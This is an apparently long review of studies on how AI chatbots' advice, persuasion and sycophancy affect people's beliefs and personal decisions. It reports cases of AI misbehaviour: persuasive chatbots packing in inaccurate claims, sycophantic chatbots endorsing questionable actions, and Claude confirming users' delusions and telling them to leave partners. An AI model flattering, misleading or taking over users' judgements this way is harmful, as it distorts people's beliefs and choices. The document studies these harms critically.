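| The best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see how it would have responded at any point in their earlier conversations. They still fell about 4 points short of the AI.

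When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the coached debaters' length and speed, its advantage disappeared and the two were equally persuasive. Normally the AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

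It isn't clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade a little, that a longer list is more likely to contain the one argument a particular person cares about, or that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. An emphatic tone doesn't explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders. It also hedged less, but adjusting for these differences didn't reduce its advantage.

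Participants were largely unable to detect the false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the partner had lied or made things up. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

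Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a second donation decision about four and a half months later.

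### How far these results apply to personal choices

Researchers instructed the chatbots in these experiments to persuade people to take one side. Ordinary assistants have no such instruction when someone asks them for advice, so the results show how strongly a one-sided case can sway people, but not how often assistants make one. A user who asks for a verdict may still get something similar, because an assistant that gives an answer will usually go on to support it.

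People also know far more about their own lives than about most government policies. The woman knows whether she likes her colleagues, and she would notice if an assistant got that wrong. She also has much more to lose than someone moving a slider on a survey. Both are reasons to expect smaller effects on personal decisions. The donation result is only limited evidence about whether changes in opinion carry over to actions, since people could give at most £1. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes didn't match its effects on behavior.

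Other differences suggest larger effects on personal decisions. Participants in the political experiments were paid, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to spend 14 minutes debating policy with a chatbot. A person with a difficult decision starts the conversation herself, may welcome a long answer, and may have more than one such conversation. The experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations on the same subject add up.

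The effect of making many claims seems the most likely to carry over to personal decisions. If the woman asks whether to resign, she may get a dozen claims about demand for restored furniture, the cost of health insurance and how employers view career breaks. She can check some of them but probably won't check them all. A long list of facts can also lead her to treat how much security she wants as a minor question.

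Persuasion fades, but that doesn't much help someone who resigns from her job on the same evening an AI persuades her to. She can't recover the job when the arguments no longer seem so good, whereas a person whose opinion on housing policy drifts back after six months has lost nothing.

### Moral advice with good reasons, bad reasons and none

The political chatbots were most persuasive when they supplied many facts. In everyday moral questions, the facts are often clear, and the hard part is deciding what to do about them. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked whether people who follow an AI's advice on such questions are convinced by its reasons or defer to its recommendation.

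In one dilemma, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

The first study gave 189 people advice written by GPT-4o on six dilemmas. Some believed it came from ChatGPT and others believed it came from a philosopher. Those who received selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who received altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but advice they believed was the philosopher's did not influence them more.

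In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma and then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI on other problems. It gave half of them sensible advice and the rest useless advice, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold "daily interpretive dance sessions". Participants rated the useless version far lower. But when AdviceAI then gave both groups the same competent advice on the original dilemma, the researchers found no difference between the groups in how much it changed their answers.

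The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option, and supported it in one of three ways:

- Good reasons, such as the usefulness of an extra $100.
- No reasons, only a recommendation and a neutral restatement of the situation.
- Absurd reasons, such as the risk that the laptop would become sentient and feel underappreciated.

The study found no evidence that good reasons persuaded people more than a bare recommendation did. Together, these two groups moved 8.4 points towards the selfish option. That is a weight of advice of only about 0.11, assuming the advice was to go all the way to the selfish end of the scale. People given absurd reasons moved about 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this result and advise caution about it.

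Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it "seems good enough". In their view, readers check the advice for obvious faults and, if they find none, adopt some of it without weighing the arguments. This would be a worrying way to take moral advice, because a person who changes their mind without understanding why hasn't become any better at judging the next case. They also cite an independent experiment, on a dilemma about sacrificing one person for others, in which adding a justification likewise didn't make advice more persuasive.

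Another possible explanation is that the good reasons told participants nothing new, since anyone can see why a person might prefer $300 to $200. People who read only the recommendation could have thought of the same reasons themselves and found them convincing. The published averages also suggest a shift of about 10 points with good reasons and 7 with none. That difference could easily be chance, but the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit from good reasons.

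This could also reconcile the study with the political experiments, where people may have been persuaded partly because many of the claims were new to them. An assistant that tells the woman that security is valuable and freedom is exciting gives her little to think about. If she still moves towards its recommendation, she is probably deferring to it.

### When people can tell good advice from bad

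People reacted appropriately to stated doubt and to obvious nonsense, both of which were visible in the advice. But reacting to doubt doesn't always lead to a better decision. To examine what would happen if a model's wording always matched its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match. In those ratings, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but their own answers were no more accurate, because they had nothing better to replace the advice they doubted.

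An assistant's honest uncertainty is therefore most useful to people who can find out more. If it tells the woman it isn't sure whether her health cover would continue after she leaves, she can ask her employer. Thinking you know a subject doesn't seem to be enough to judge advice about it. In the exam experiments, participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it. The students in *Invisible Saboteurs*, who had some real training, still followed a lot of useless advice.

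People may also be selective about which advice they follow for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, with higher reported numbers earning more money. Some first read advice encouraging honesty, and others read advice encouraging lying. The advice to lie increased dishonesty, while the advice to be honest had no effect. It made no difference whether a person or an AI had written the advice, or whether participants knew which.

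These participants clearly weren't deferring to whatever they read. They may have taken the advice to lie as permission to do something profitable, although the advice to be honest may also have failed because they already knew they should be honest. The AI was GPT-J, an early model far less capable than current assistants, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of fluent modern advice. But it suggests that a confident verdict could influence the woman more if it favored what she already wanted to do.

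Following an assistant's advice can be reasonable, because the advice may be better than the alternatives. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared the top-rated replies to 50 requests for help on a Reddit forum about self-discipline with answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Raters with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, ranked the replies without knowing who had written them. They placed both models' answers above the top-rated human ones, by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o, which had been among the most sycophantic models in the ELEPHANT tests, also beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

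Experienced raters are better judges than a random sample of the public, but they too judged the advice from its text, and nobody in that study followed it for six months and reported the results. If people take length and clear presentation as signs of quality, some of the models' lead may come from the same features that made wrong answers convincing in the exam experiments.

Advice is most likely to mislead people when it is plausible, wrong and hard for them to check. The woman would probably notice if an assistant misjudged how she feels about her job. She would be less likely to catch a false claim about what furniture repairers earn, especially if it were one of twelve claims in a well-organised reply. And if the assistant recommended staying because it assumed that security matters more to her than it does, fact-checking wouldn't reveal the mistake, so she would have to notice the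 assumption herself.

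## Trials lasting days or weeks

A study that ends after one conversation can record what people intend to do, but not what they do later or whether they come back for more advice. Three trials followed people for longer. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues asked people two to three weeks after one conversation whether they had taken the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot 12 times in three weeks, and in *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had them talk to one on five consecutive days.

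| Trial | People | Conversations | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One, lasting 20 minutes | Whether people discussed a personal problem or a hobby, and how the chatbot gave advice |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 12 over three weeks | Whether people had a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Five, lasting 15 to 20 minutes each | What the chatbot knew about the person |

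### Whether people act on the advice

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran their trial in July 2025 with a broadly representative sample of UK adults. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about it, such as whether their job was boring or whether they had chosen the wrong career. About eight in nine then discussed a problem in that area with GPT-4o. The rest, the control group, talked to it about a hobby or interest.

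About 95 per cent of participants returned for the follow-up. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. The control group also had advice to follow because GPT-4o made suggestions in roughly two of every five exchanges about hobbies.

How much influence this shows depends on what the advice was and what people would have done anyway. If the woman with the insurance job had taken part, the chatbot might have told her to update her CV, track her spending and talk to her manager. If she then updated her CV, she could truthfully say she had followed the advice, even though she had been meaning to do it for months. The trial did not measure what people already intended to do.

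This may help explain why the rate looks so high beside the results of Landes and colleagues, whose participants moved only about a tenth of the way towards a selfish recommendation. The two figures aren't on the same scale, but Landes and colleagues fixed their recommendation in advance, whereas people in a 20-minute conversation help shape the advice they get. However, participants were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which counts against this explanation because they presumably hadn't already been planning to do what it suggested.

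All of these figures rely on participants' own reports. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may have misremembered what they did or wanted to make a good impression. The 16-point difference between the groups is more trustworthy than the 75 per cent, because people in both groups had the same reasons to exaggerate. But it compares advice about a problem with advice about a pastime, and people may have had more reason to act on advice about a problem. The trial also had no group that received advice from a friend or a counsellor, so it can't show whether people follow a chatbot more readily than they follow a person.

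### High-stakes advice

The researchers had a language model rate the most important piece of advice in each conversation for its consequences, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. Over 60 per cent of people who received high or very high stakes advice said they had followed it. The researchers found no reliable relationship between the stakes and whether people followed the advice, and concluded that users do not become more cautious when the stakes are higher.

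That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. People may have been somewhat more cautious when the stakes were higher, since the estimate leaned towards them following advice less often, although the difference could be due to chance. Most participants also raised fairly low-stakes issues. The model rated the most important piece of advice, but participants may have been thinking of another piece when they said they had followed the advice. For example, someone whose chatbot recommended a change of career might have only read some job advertisements and still reported following the advice.

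The severity of the problem mattered more. People were most likely to follow advice on problems of intermediate severity and least likely on problems they considered very severe, though even then the rate was 62 per cent. In a separate breakdown by topic, people followed advice about health more often (73 per cent) than advice about careers (65 per cent). All the rates in that breakdown are below the overall 75.6 per cent, so the researchers presumably counted a different set of people, but the order suggests that people were somewhat more cautious about work.

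Half of the advice chatbots had safety-oriented instructions, which included making decisions collaboratively with the user and not forcing decisions on them. These instructions made no detectable difference to how many people followed the advice. The result is weak evidence about collaboration, because the instructions also covered things like accuracy, checking for medical risks and referring people to experts.

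### The version of GPT-4o and its safety filter

The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which was 14 months old at the time of the trial. It predates both the version that did badly in the ELEPHANT tests and the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Newer assistants may give better advice, which people would have good reason to follow, or may argue for bad advice more persuasively. The 75 per cent figure therefore may not apply to current assistants, and theirs could be higher or lower.

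Unlike ordinary users, participants were also protected by a filter, a second model that checked every reply and made the chatbot rewrite any that looked harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand. They judged that 0.09 per cent of all replies were potentially harmful, and that 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one without the filter. These figures suggest that blatantly bad advice was rare, but subtler faults are harder to count because the doctors, counsellors and career coaches who helped to train the filter often disagreed about how harmful a piece of advice was.

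### Well-being after the advice

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, sleep and work, into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the researchers found no difference. Between 6 and 8 per cent of each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the rates were similar with or without personal advice.

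People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, but the same was true of people who had followed advice about a hobby. Perhaps acting on any suggestion helps people, or perhaps those who were ready to make changes both took the advice and felt better.

The trial found that personal advice was no better for well-being than a chat about hobbies. Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, it did not test whether advice was better than no chat at all. General well-being is also a crude measure of advice. One conversation about a difficult manager could help someone a good deal without changing how they sleep, and a sound decision can make a person miserable for a few weeks.

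### What people want from a chatbot and from a friend

The UK trial did not vary how sycophantic the chatbot was. The researchers used a language model to score the conversations for sycophancy and found no clear link between the overall score and whether people followed the advice. In an exploratory analysis, people who received more flattery were more likely to follow the advice, but people who draw flattery out of a chatbot may differ in other ways from people who don't.

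Ibrahim and colleagues varied sycophancy directly. They first asked 228 people to describe a situation they wanted advice on and to rate how important different kinds of support would be, either from an AI or from somebody close to them. People wanted more emotional support from those close to them than from an AI (by 0.77 standard deviations) and more recognition of their strengths (by 0.64). They wanted practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both.

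In the team's single-conversation experiments, the sycophantic chatbot was better than the neutral one at providing emotional support and recognition. The three-week trial tested whether repeated conversations of that kind would affect people's relationships.

### Three weeks with an affirming chatbot

The researchers recruited a sample of Americans that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The challenging version questioned people's views and pointed out flaws in their reasoning. All three chatbots ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and none had memory of earlier conversations.

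People with a chatbot talked to it four times a week, and about 84 per cent of them completed all 12 conversations. Each time, they chose from 16 topics that the researchers had designed around questionable actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. These topics gave the sycophantic chatbot plenty of opportunities to endorse a bad idea, so the trial is a guide to situations where affirmation is risky, not to everything people ask about.

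Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to ask their chatbot for personal advice and how inclined to ask close friends and family. The trial's main finding was that the gap between these ratings was 0.37 points smaller, on a 7-point scale, with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues describe people in the sycophantic group as nearly as likely to seek advice from the chatbot as from those close to them.

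People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 on average compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not report spending less time with others.

### How large these effects are

The difference in satisfaction is 0.19 points, which is about how much an average would fall if one person in five gave an answer one point lower and nobody else's answer changed. That is 0.20 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between people in the same group.

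If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic chatbot group will be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the chatbots had the same effect. The difference in where people would turn for advice is about the same size in standard deviations (0.19), but larger in points because answers to that question vary more.

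Effects this small would be hard to notice in any one person, though Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they could matter across hundreds of millions of users. That is reasonable if the effects last, but the trial ended after three weeks and can't show whether they would grow, level off or fade. The shift towards the chatbot appeared early and persisted, with little sign of growing. People did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group.

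### What the group without a chatbot can't show

The comparison with the neutral chatbot doesn't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their friends or the neutral one made them more satisfied. The researchers measured satisfaction in weekly surveys, but people without a chatbot completed surveys only at the beginning and end of the trial, so there are no weekly figures for them.

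Ibrahim and colleagues favour the first explanation, and propose that friends and family seem less satisfying when a chatbot offers understanding without effort. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. The smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction between the groups. But the researchers randomised which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt, so something else that differed between the groups could have affected both that feeling and their satisfaction. The team's separate study of blame after a single conversation did not support another explanation, that the chatbot had turned people against those they were quarrelling with.

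### Humility, self-rating and certainty

The trial found little evidence that weeks of affirmation made people conceited. People who used the sycophantic chatbot did not differ from the neutral group in intellectual humility, which is roughly the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. They also did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person, although Rathje and colleagues had found such an effect in short experiments. They rated themselves slightly more favourably against the particular people in their lives, but this difference could have been due to chance.

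These results make large changes in character over three weeks unlikely, but they don't rule out small ones. With roughly 340 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and the effects it did find were only about twice that size.

The sycophantic group's certainty also did not rise over the three weeks, but stayed flat or declined slightly. After their conversations, people in this group were more certain of their views than people in the challenging group, but no more certain than those in the neutral group. The Bayesian models would predict rising certainty if each conversation added to the last. However, those models describe one factual question discussed over many rounds, while participants here changed topics and started afresh each time.

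The sycophantic chatbot did make people more willing to act on its advice, which was more focused on the user and less considerate of others than the other two chatbots' advice. People might therefore act on worse advice without becoming surer of their views or thinking more highly of themselves. They stated only their intention to act, right after each conversation, and this doesn't show who was making the decisions. Other researchers later examined the trial's logs for oracle use.

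### Five days with a chatbot that knows the user

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked whether people rely more on a chatbot that knows them. Participants discussed relationships every day, starting with what they valued in a healthy relationship and ending with a plan for a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- Without personalisation, the chatbot started afresh each day.
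- With memory, it received a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- With a survey profile, it received a summary of a long questionnaire about the person's personality, values, recent life events and goals.

After the fifth conversation, participants took a test of overreliance. They had to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip, and could open a window in which an AI assistant offered 20 suggestions. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers told participants they would earn 10 cents for each valid use and a further $2 if every use on their list was valid, but paid everyone in full.

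The promised payments gave people a strong reason to check the suggestions. Adding a doubtful suggestion to an entirely valid list meant risking $2 to gain 10 cents, which was worthwhile only if the person was more than 95 per cent sure the suggestion was valid. The measure of overreliance was the number of impossible suggestions people copied.

Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed how many impossible suggestions people accepted. Compared with the group without personalisation, people whose chatbot had memory accepted an estimated 0.12 more, and people with a survey profile accepted an estimated 0.17 more. The results make an increase of much more than half a suggestion unlikely in either group. People in the memory group accepted about half a suggestion more from the plausible list, but this finding was exploratory, and accepting those suggestions was sensible.

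The task is weak evidence about personal decisions. Whether a paperclip can slice bread is a factual question that people can settle for themselves, and the suggestions were unrelated to the relationship advice they had been receiving. Some of the "impossible" uses are also debatable. One was replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised paperclip could do, though not well. Someone might have copied that suggestion because they knew more than the researchers expected.

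### Repeated use and personalisation

Participants' attitudes changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and to rate it as more competent and useful. In the group without personalisation, closeness rose by about 0.6 points on a seven-picture scale between the first and fifth days, and readiness to act on the chatbot's advice rose by about 0.3 points on a 7-point scale.

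The researchers randomised personalisation but not the number of conversations, so the evidence that repeated use caused these changes is weaker. The topics also changed between conversations. If everyone took them in the listed order, people finished by planning a conversation they needed to have, which may have produced more usable advice than reflecting on an ideal relationship. The study also cannot show whether repeated use increased overreliance, because participants did the paperclip task only once, at the end.

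Personalisation initially made people less ready to act on the advice. After the first conversation, readiness was 0.34 points lower with memory and 0.39 points lower with a survey profile than without personalisation. The chatbot's memory was empty on the first day, so its additional instructions on how to personalise replies probably caused the difference in the memory group. By the fifth day, the difference for the survey group had roughly halved.

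In the UK trial, by contrast, personalisation increased the share of people who said they had followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The two trials measured different things, and people can be unenthusiastic about advice on the day but still take it later. The UK chatbot also had people's answers to questions about the problem they wanted to discuss, which probably made its advice more practical, while the survey profile in the other trial covered a person's life in general. Both effects are small, and neither trial tested an assistant that had accumulated months of a person's conversations.

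### Turning to AI instead of people

At the end of the five-day trial, participants said they would be more comfortable seeking advice from the chatbot than from a friend, an expert or an acquaintance, after adjusting for their comfort at the start. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advisers fell in the memory group and the group without personalisation, but not in the survey group. They suggest that a chatbot that uses stored personal data may seem more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend.

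This resembles the shift in the three-week trial, but the evidence is weaker. Everyone in the five-day trial used a chatbot, so there is no comparison group to show how these ratings would have changed without one. The question was also about AI chatbots in general at the start but about the particular chatbot the person had been using at the end, so people could have reported more comfort even if their view of AI had stayed the same.

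The three-week trial is therefore the better evidence that the way a chatbot responds can affect where people would go for advice. But people reported this inclination while they were being paid to use the chatbot regularly. The woman with the insurance job might say she was as inclined to ask a chatbot as her sister, but still ring her sister first when she had a resignation letter in front of her. None of the trials recorded whom people actually consulted about their next problem.

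### Good decisions, and deciding alone

None of the trials measured whether people made better or worse decisions either. Someone who feels better two weeks after following advice may still have been wrong to follow it. If the woman had resigned the day after her conversation, she might still have been working out her notice at the follow-up, earning her salary and not yet drawing on her savings.

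No trial measured self-trust directly. Akbulut and colleagues came closest, with a short scale of self-efficacy, people's belief that they can deal with problems themselves. Before and after the five days, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I am able to solve most problems on my own". The answers did not differ between the three groups, which suggests that five days of personalisation had little effect on this belief. But all three groups had used a chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether chatbot use itself strengthens or weakens self-trust.

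Believing you can solve problems is also different from being able to. To test ability, researchers could take the chatbot away after several weeks and ask people to work through a new personal problem alone. They could compare these people with others who had never had the chatbot, looking at which considerations they raised unprompted, whether they could reach and explain a decision, and how soon they wanted someone else to confirm it.

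## Records of real conversations

Researchers paid the people in these trials to talk to a chatbot, often about subjects the researchers had chosen. Records of ordinary use show what people ask on their own. In 2026, two research teams searched such records for signs that people were letting an assistant judge or decide for them. One team covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and the other about 210,000 messages to several assistants.

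### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how conversations with Claude might weaken people's control over their own lives. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in five assistants. The 2026 paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

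A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They compare it to a doctor's power to control a patient's prescriptions and shape what the patient believes about the illness. That power creates a potential for harm even if the doctor always uses it well.

The study distinguishes three kinds of potential:

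- Reality distortion potential is the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude told them this was "CONFIRMED".
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user lets the assistant decide what is right, wrong or important. In another group, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users that they had to leave.
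- Action distortion potential arises when a user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express their values. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying, and then came back for the next one.

A summary by Anthropic applies the three kinds to someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about how well they would suit other work. It might lead them to put pay and job titles above the creative fulfilment they really care about. Or it might draft a cover letter that relies on qualifications they aren't confident in, and they might send it unchanged.

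Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to people rather than by their abilities, so they don't count the loss of a skill unless the person needs it to see their situation accurately or act on their values. The woman with the insurance job could therefore lose confidence in her judgement without counting as disempowered, as long as her beliefs and choices stayed sound.

### How one Claude model rated another's conversations

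The researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. They analysed it as follows, without anyone reading the transcripts:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that had little to do with the question, such as requests for help with code. It kept 110,233, or about 7 per cent.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely.
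3. Opus wrote short descriptions of what had happened. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group.

The phrases quoted above come from these summaries. They illustrate what users and Claude wrote and are not verbatim extracts.

The researchers checked Opus's ratings against human ratings of 50 conversations. The two matched exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time. This is good enough to show broad patterns, but not to count rare events accurately. For example, the researchers found severe action distortion potential in about one conversation in 6,000, or about 250 in the whole sample. If Opus had wrongly given that rating to one in 1,000 of the conversations it examined, about 110 of the 250 would be mistakes. A check of 50 conversations couldn't detect so low an error rate. In a separate test, the small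 model wrongly discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one kind of potential.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, using its own models as judges, and it has an interest in finding that serious problems are rare. *Who's in Charge?* appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, but outsiders can't check its results against the conversations, which are private. However, Anthropic published several unflattering results, and the researchers released their rating instructions so that other companies could run the same analysis.

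### How common the risk was

The table shows how often each kind of potential occurred, using the rates in Anthropic's summary. The last column simplifies the criteria for a severe rating.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe | What a severe rating required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | About 1 in 245 | About 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information |
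| Value judgement distortion | About 1 in 210 | About 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically left moral judgements to Claude |
| Action distortion | About 1 in 113 | About 1 in 6,000 | The user handed over many decisions in different areas of life |

Most ordinary decisions would not meet the severe criteria. If the woman asked Claude whether to resign and did whatever it told her, the conversation would probably count as moderate at most, because she had handed over only one decision. The moderate rates are therefore the better guide to personal advice. Action distortion is the rarest kind of distortion at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level.

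Small rates can still mean large numbers. If an assistant had 100 million conversations and one in 1,300 carried severe reality distortion potential, that would be about 77,000 conversations. The same calculation gives about 48,000 for value judgements and 17,000 for actions. These figures apply Claude's rates to a hypothetical total, and other assistants have different users and behave differently. They also count conversations, not people, so one daily user could account for many of them. Adding the three figures would count some conversations more than once.

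A rating of moderate or severe potential does not mean that anyone came to harm. The researchers had Opus check the conversations with those ratings for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048 per cent of all conversations, it found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, which is roughly one in ten of those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. In 0.018 per cent of all conversations, it found signs that users had acted against their own values, which is roughly one in fifty of those with moderate or severe action distortion potential. It found no such signs for value judgements.

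Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude. The figures are also rough, because the researchers had only a handful of clear examples for checking this part of the method. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

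### Riskier subjects and circumstances

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried the most risk. About 8 per cent of them had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5 per cent of conversations about health or about society and culture. (All three rates are slightly higher in Anthropic's chart.) The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, the most common subject.

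The rate was also below 1 per cent for education and career, the category that would include the woman's question. But that category covered more than a third of all conversations, many of them presumably about homework or CVs rather than difficult decisions. The rate for people wondering whether to resign could be much higher.

Anthropic's report on requests for personal guidance in March and April 2026 used a classifier to judge whether Claude pushed back when it should, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. These rates are far higher than one in 1,300 because they cover only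 people who asked for guidance and include even mild sycophancy.

Sycophancy was also the most common source of reality distortion potential in the disempowerment study. In those cases, Claude usually affirmed something the user already believed, often about another person's thoughts or feelings, and rarely made things up. The conversations tended to escalate as users sought approval, received it and built further claims on it. This resembles the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated, although the records can't show whether Claude's approval caused the escalation.

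In the other two kinds of conversation, users typically asked outright for a verdict or a script and accepted what they got. The risk usually stayed about the same throughout. Anthropic concludes that users were giving up control voluntarily, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting", and that reducing sycophancy would therefore not be enough.

The study also measured four circumstances that it calls amplifying factors:

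- Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300.
- Severe attachment to the assistant, such as treating it as a romantic partner, appeared in about one in 1,200.
- Severe reliance, where users said that they couldn't get through the day without it, appeared in about one in 2,500.
- Severe authority projection, where users submitted to it as a master or a divine figure, appeared in about one in 3,900.

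Disempowerment potential was generally more common in conversations where these factors were stronger, and so were signs of actual disempowerment. But this doesn't show that vulnerability or attachment made people easier to mislead, because the same model rated the factors and the potential from the same transcript, and some of the criteria overlap. For example, a user who writes "you know better than me" is projecting authority onto the AI and also offering to hand over a judgement.

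### Users' ratings and the rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Conversations with signs that the user had acted against their values had a below-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The researchers identified these conversations partly by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. They also compared different conversations, rather than ratings from the same people before and after acting, so the result doesn't show that people like this kind of help until they act on it.

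Users who appeared to have adopted a distorted belief still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, presumably because they hadn't realised anything was wrong. A company that relied on such ratings, as OpenAI partly did before its April 2025 update, would get no warning from these users.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would encourage this behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite Claude to take over a judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model pick the best from samples of different sizes. Picking from more replies changed the share of chosen replies that took over the judgement very little, which suggests that the reward model did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour on this test.

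In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so the trend wasn't only due to more people discussing them. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, which suggests the new models weren't the only cause.

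The trend may reflect changes in who sends ratings as much as changes in how people use Claude. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people have a reason to report them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings even if they are no more common. Users may also have become more willing to confide in an assistant. The study can't separate these explanations.

### The four oracle roles

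The disempowerment study focuses on troubling conversations, while Cheng and colleagues look at how people word much more ordinary personal questions. They divide these questions into four tasks. For each task, an assistant can act as an oracle and supply the answer, or take another role that leaves more of the work to the user. The sample prompts in the table come from their paper.

| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
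|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging whether something is right or appropriate | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
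| Writing to someone | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Can you make my email more concise" |

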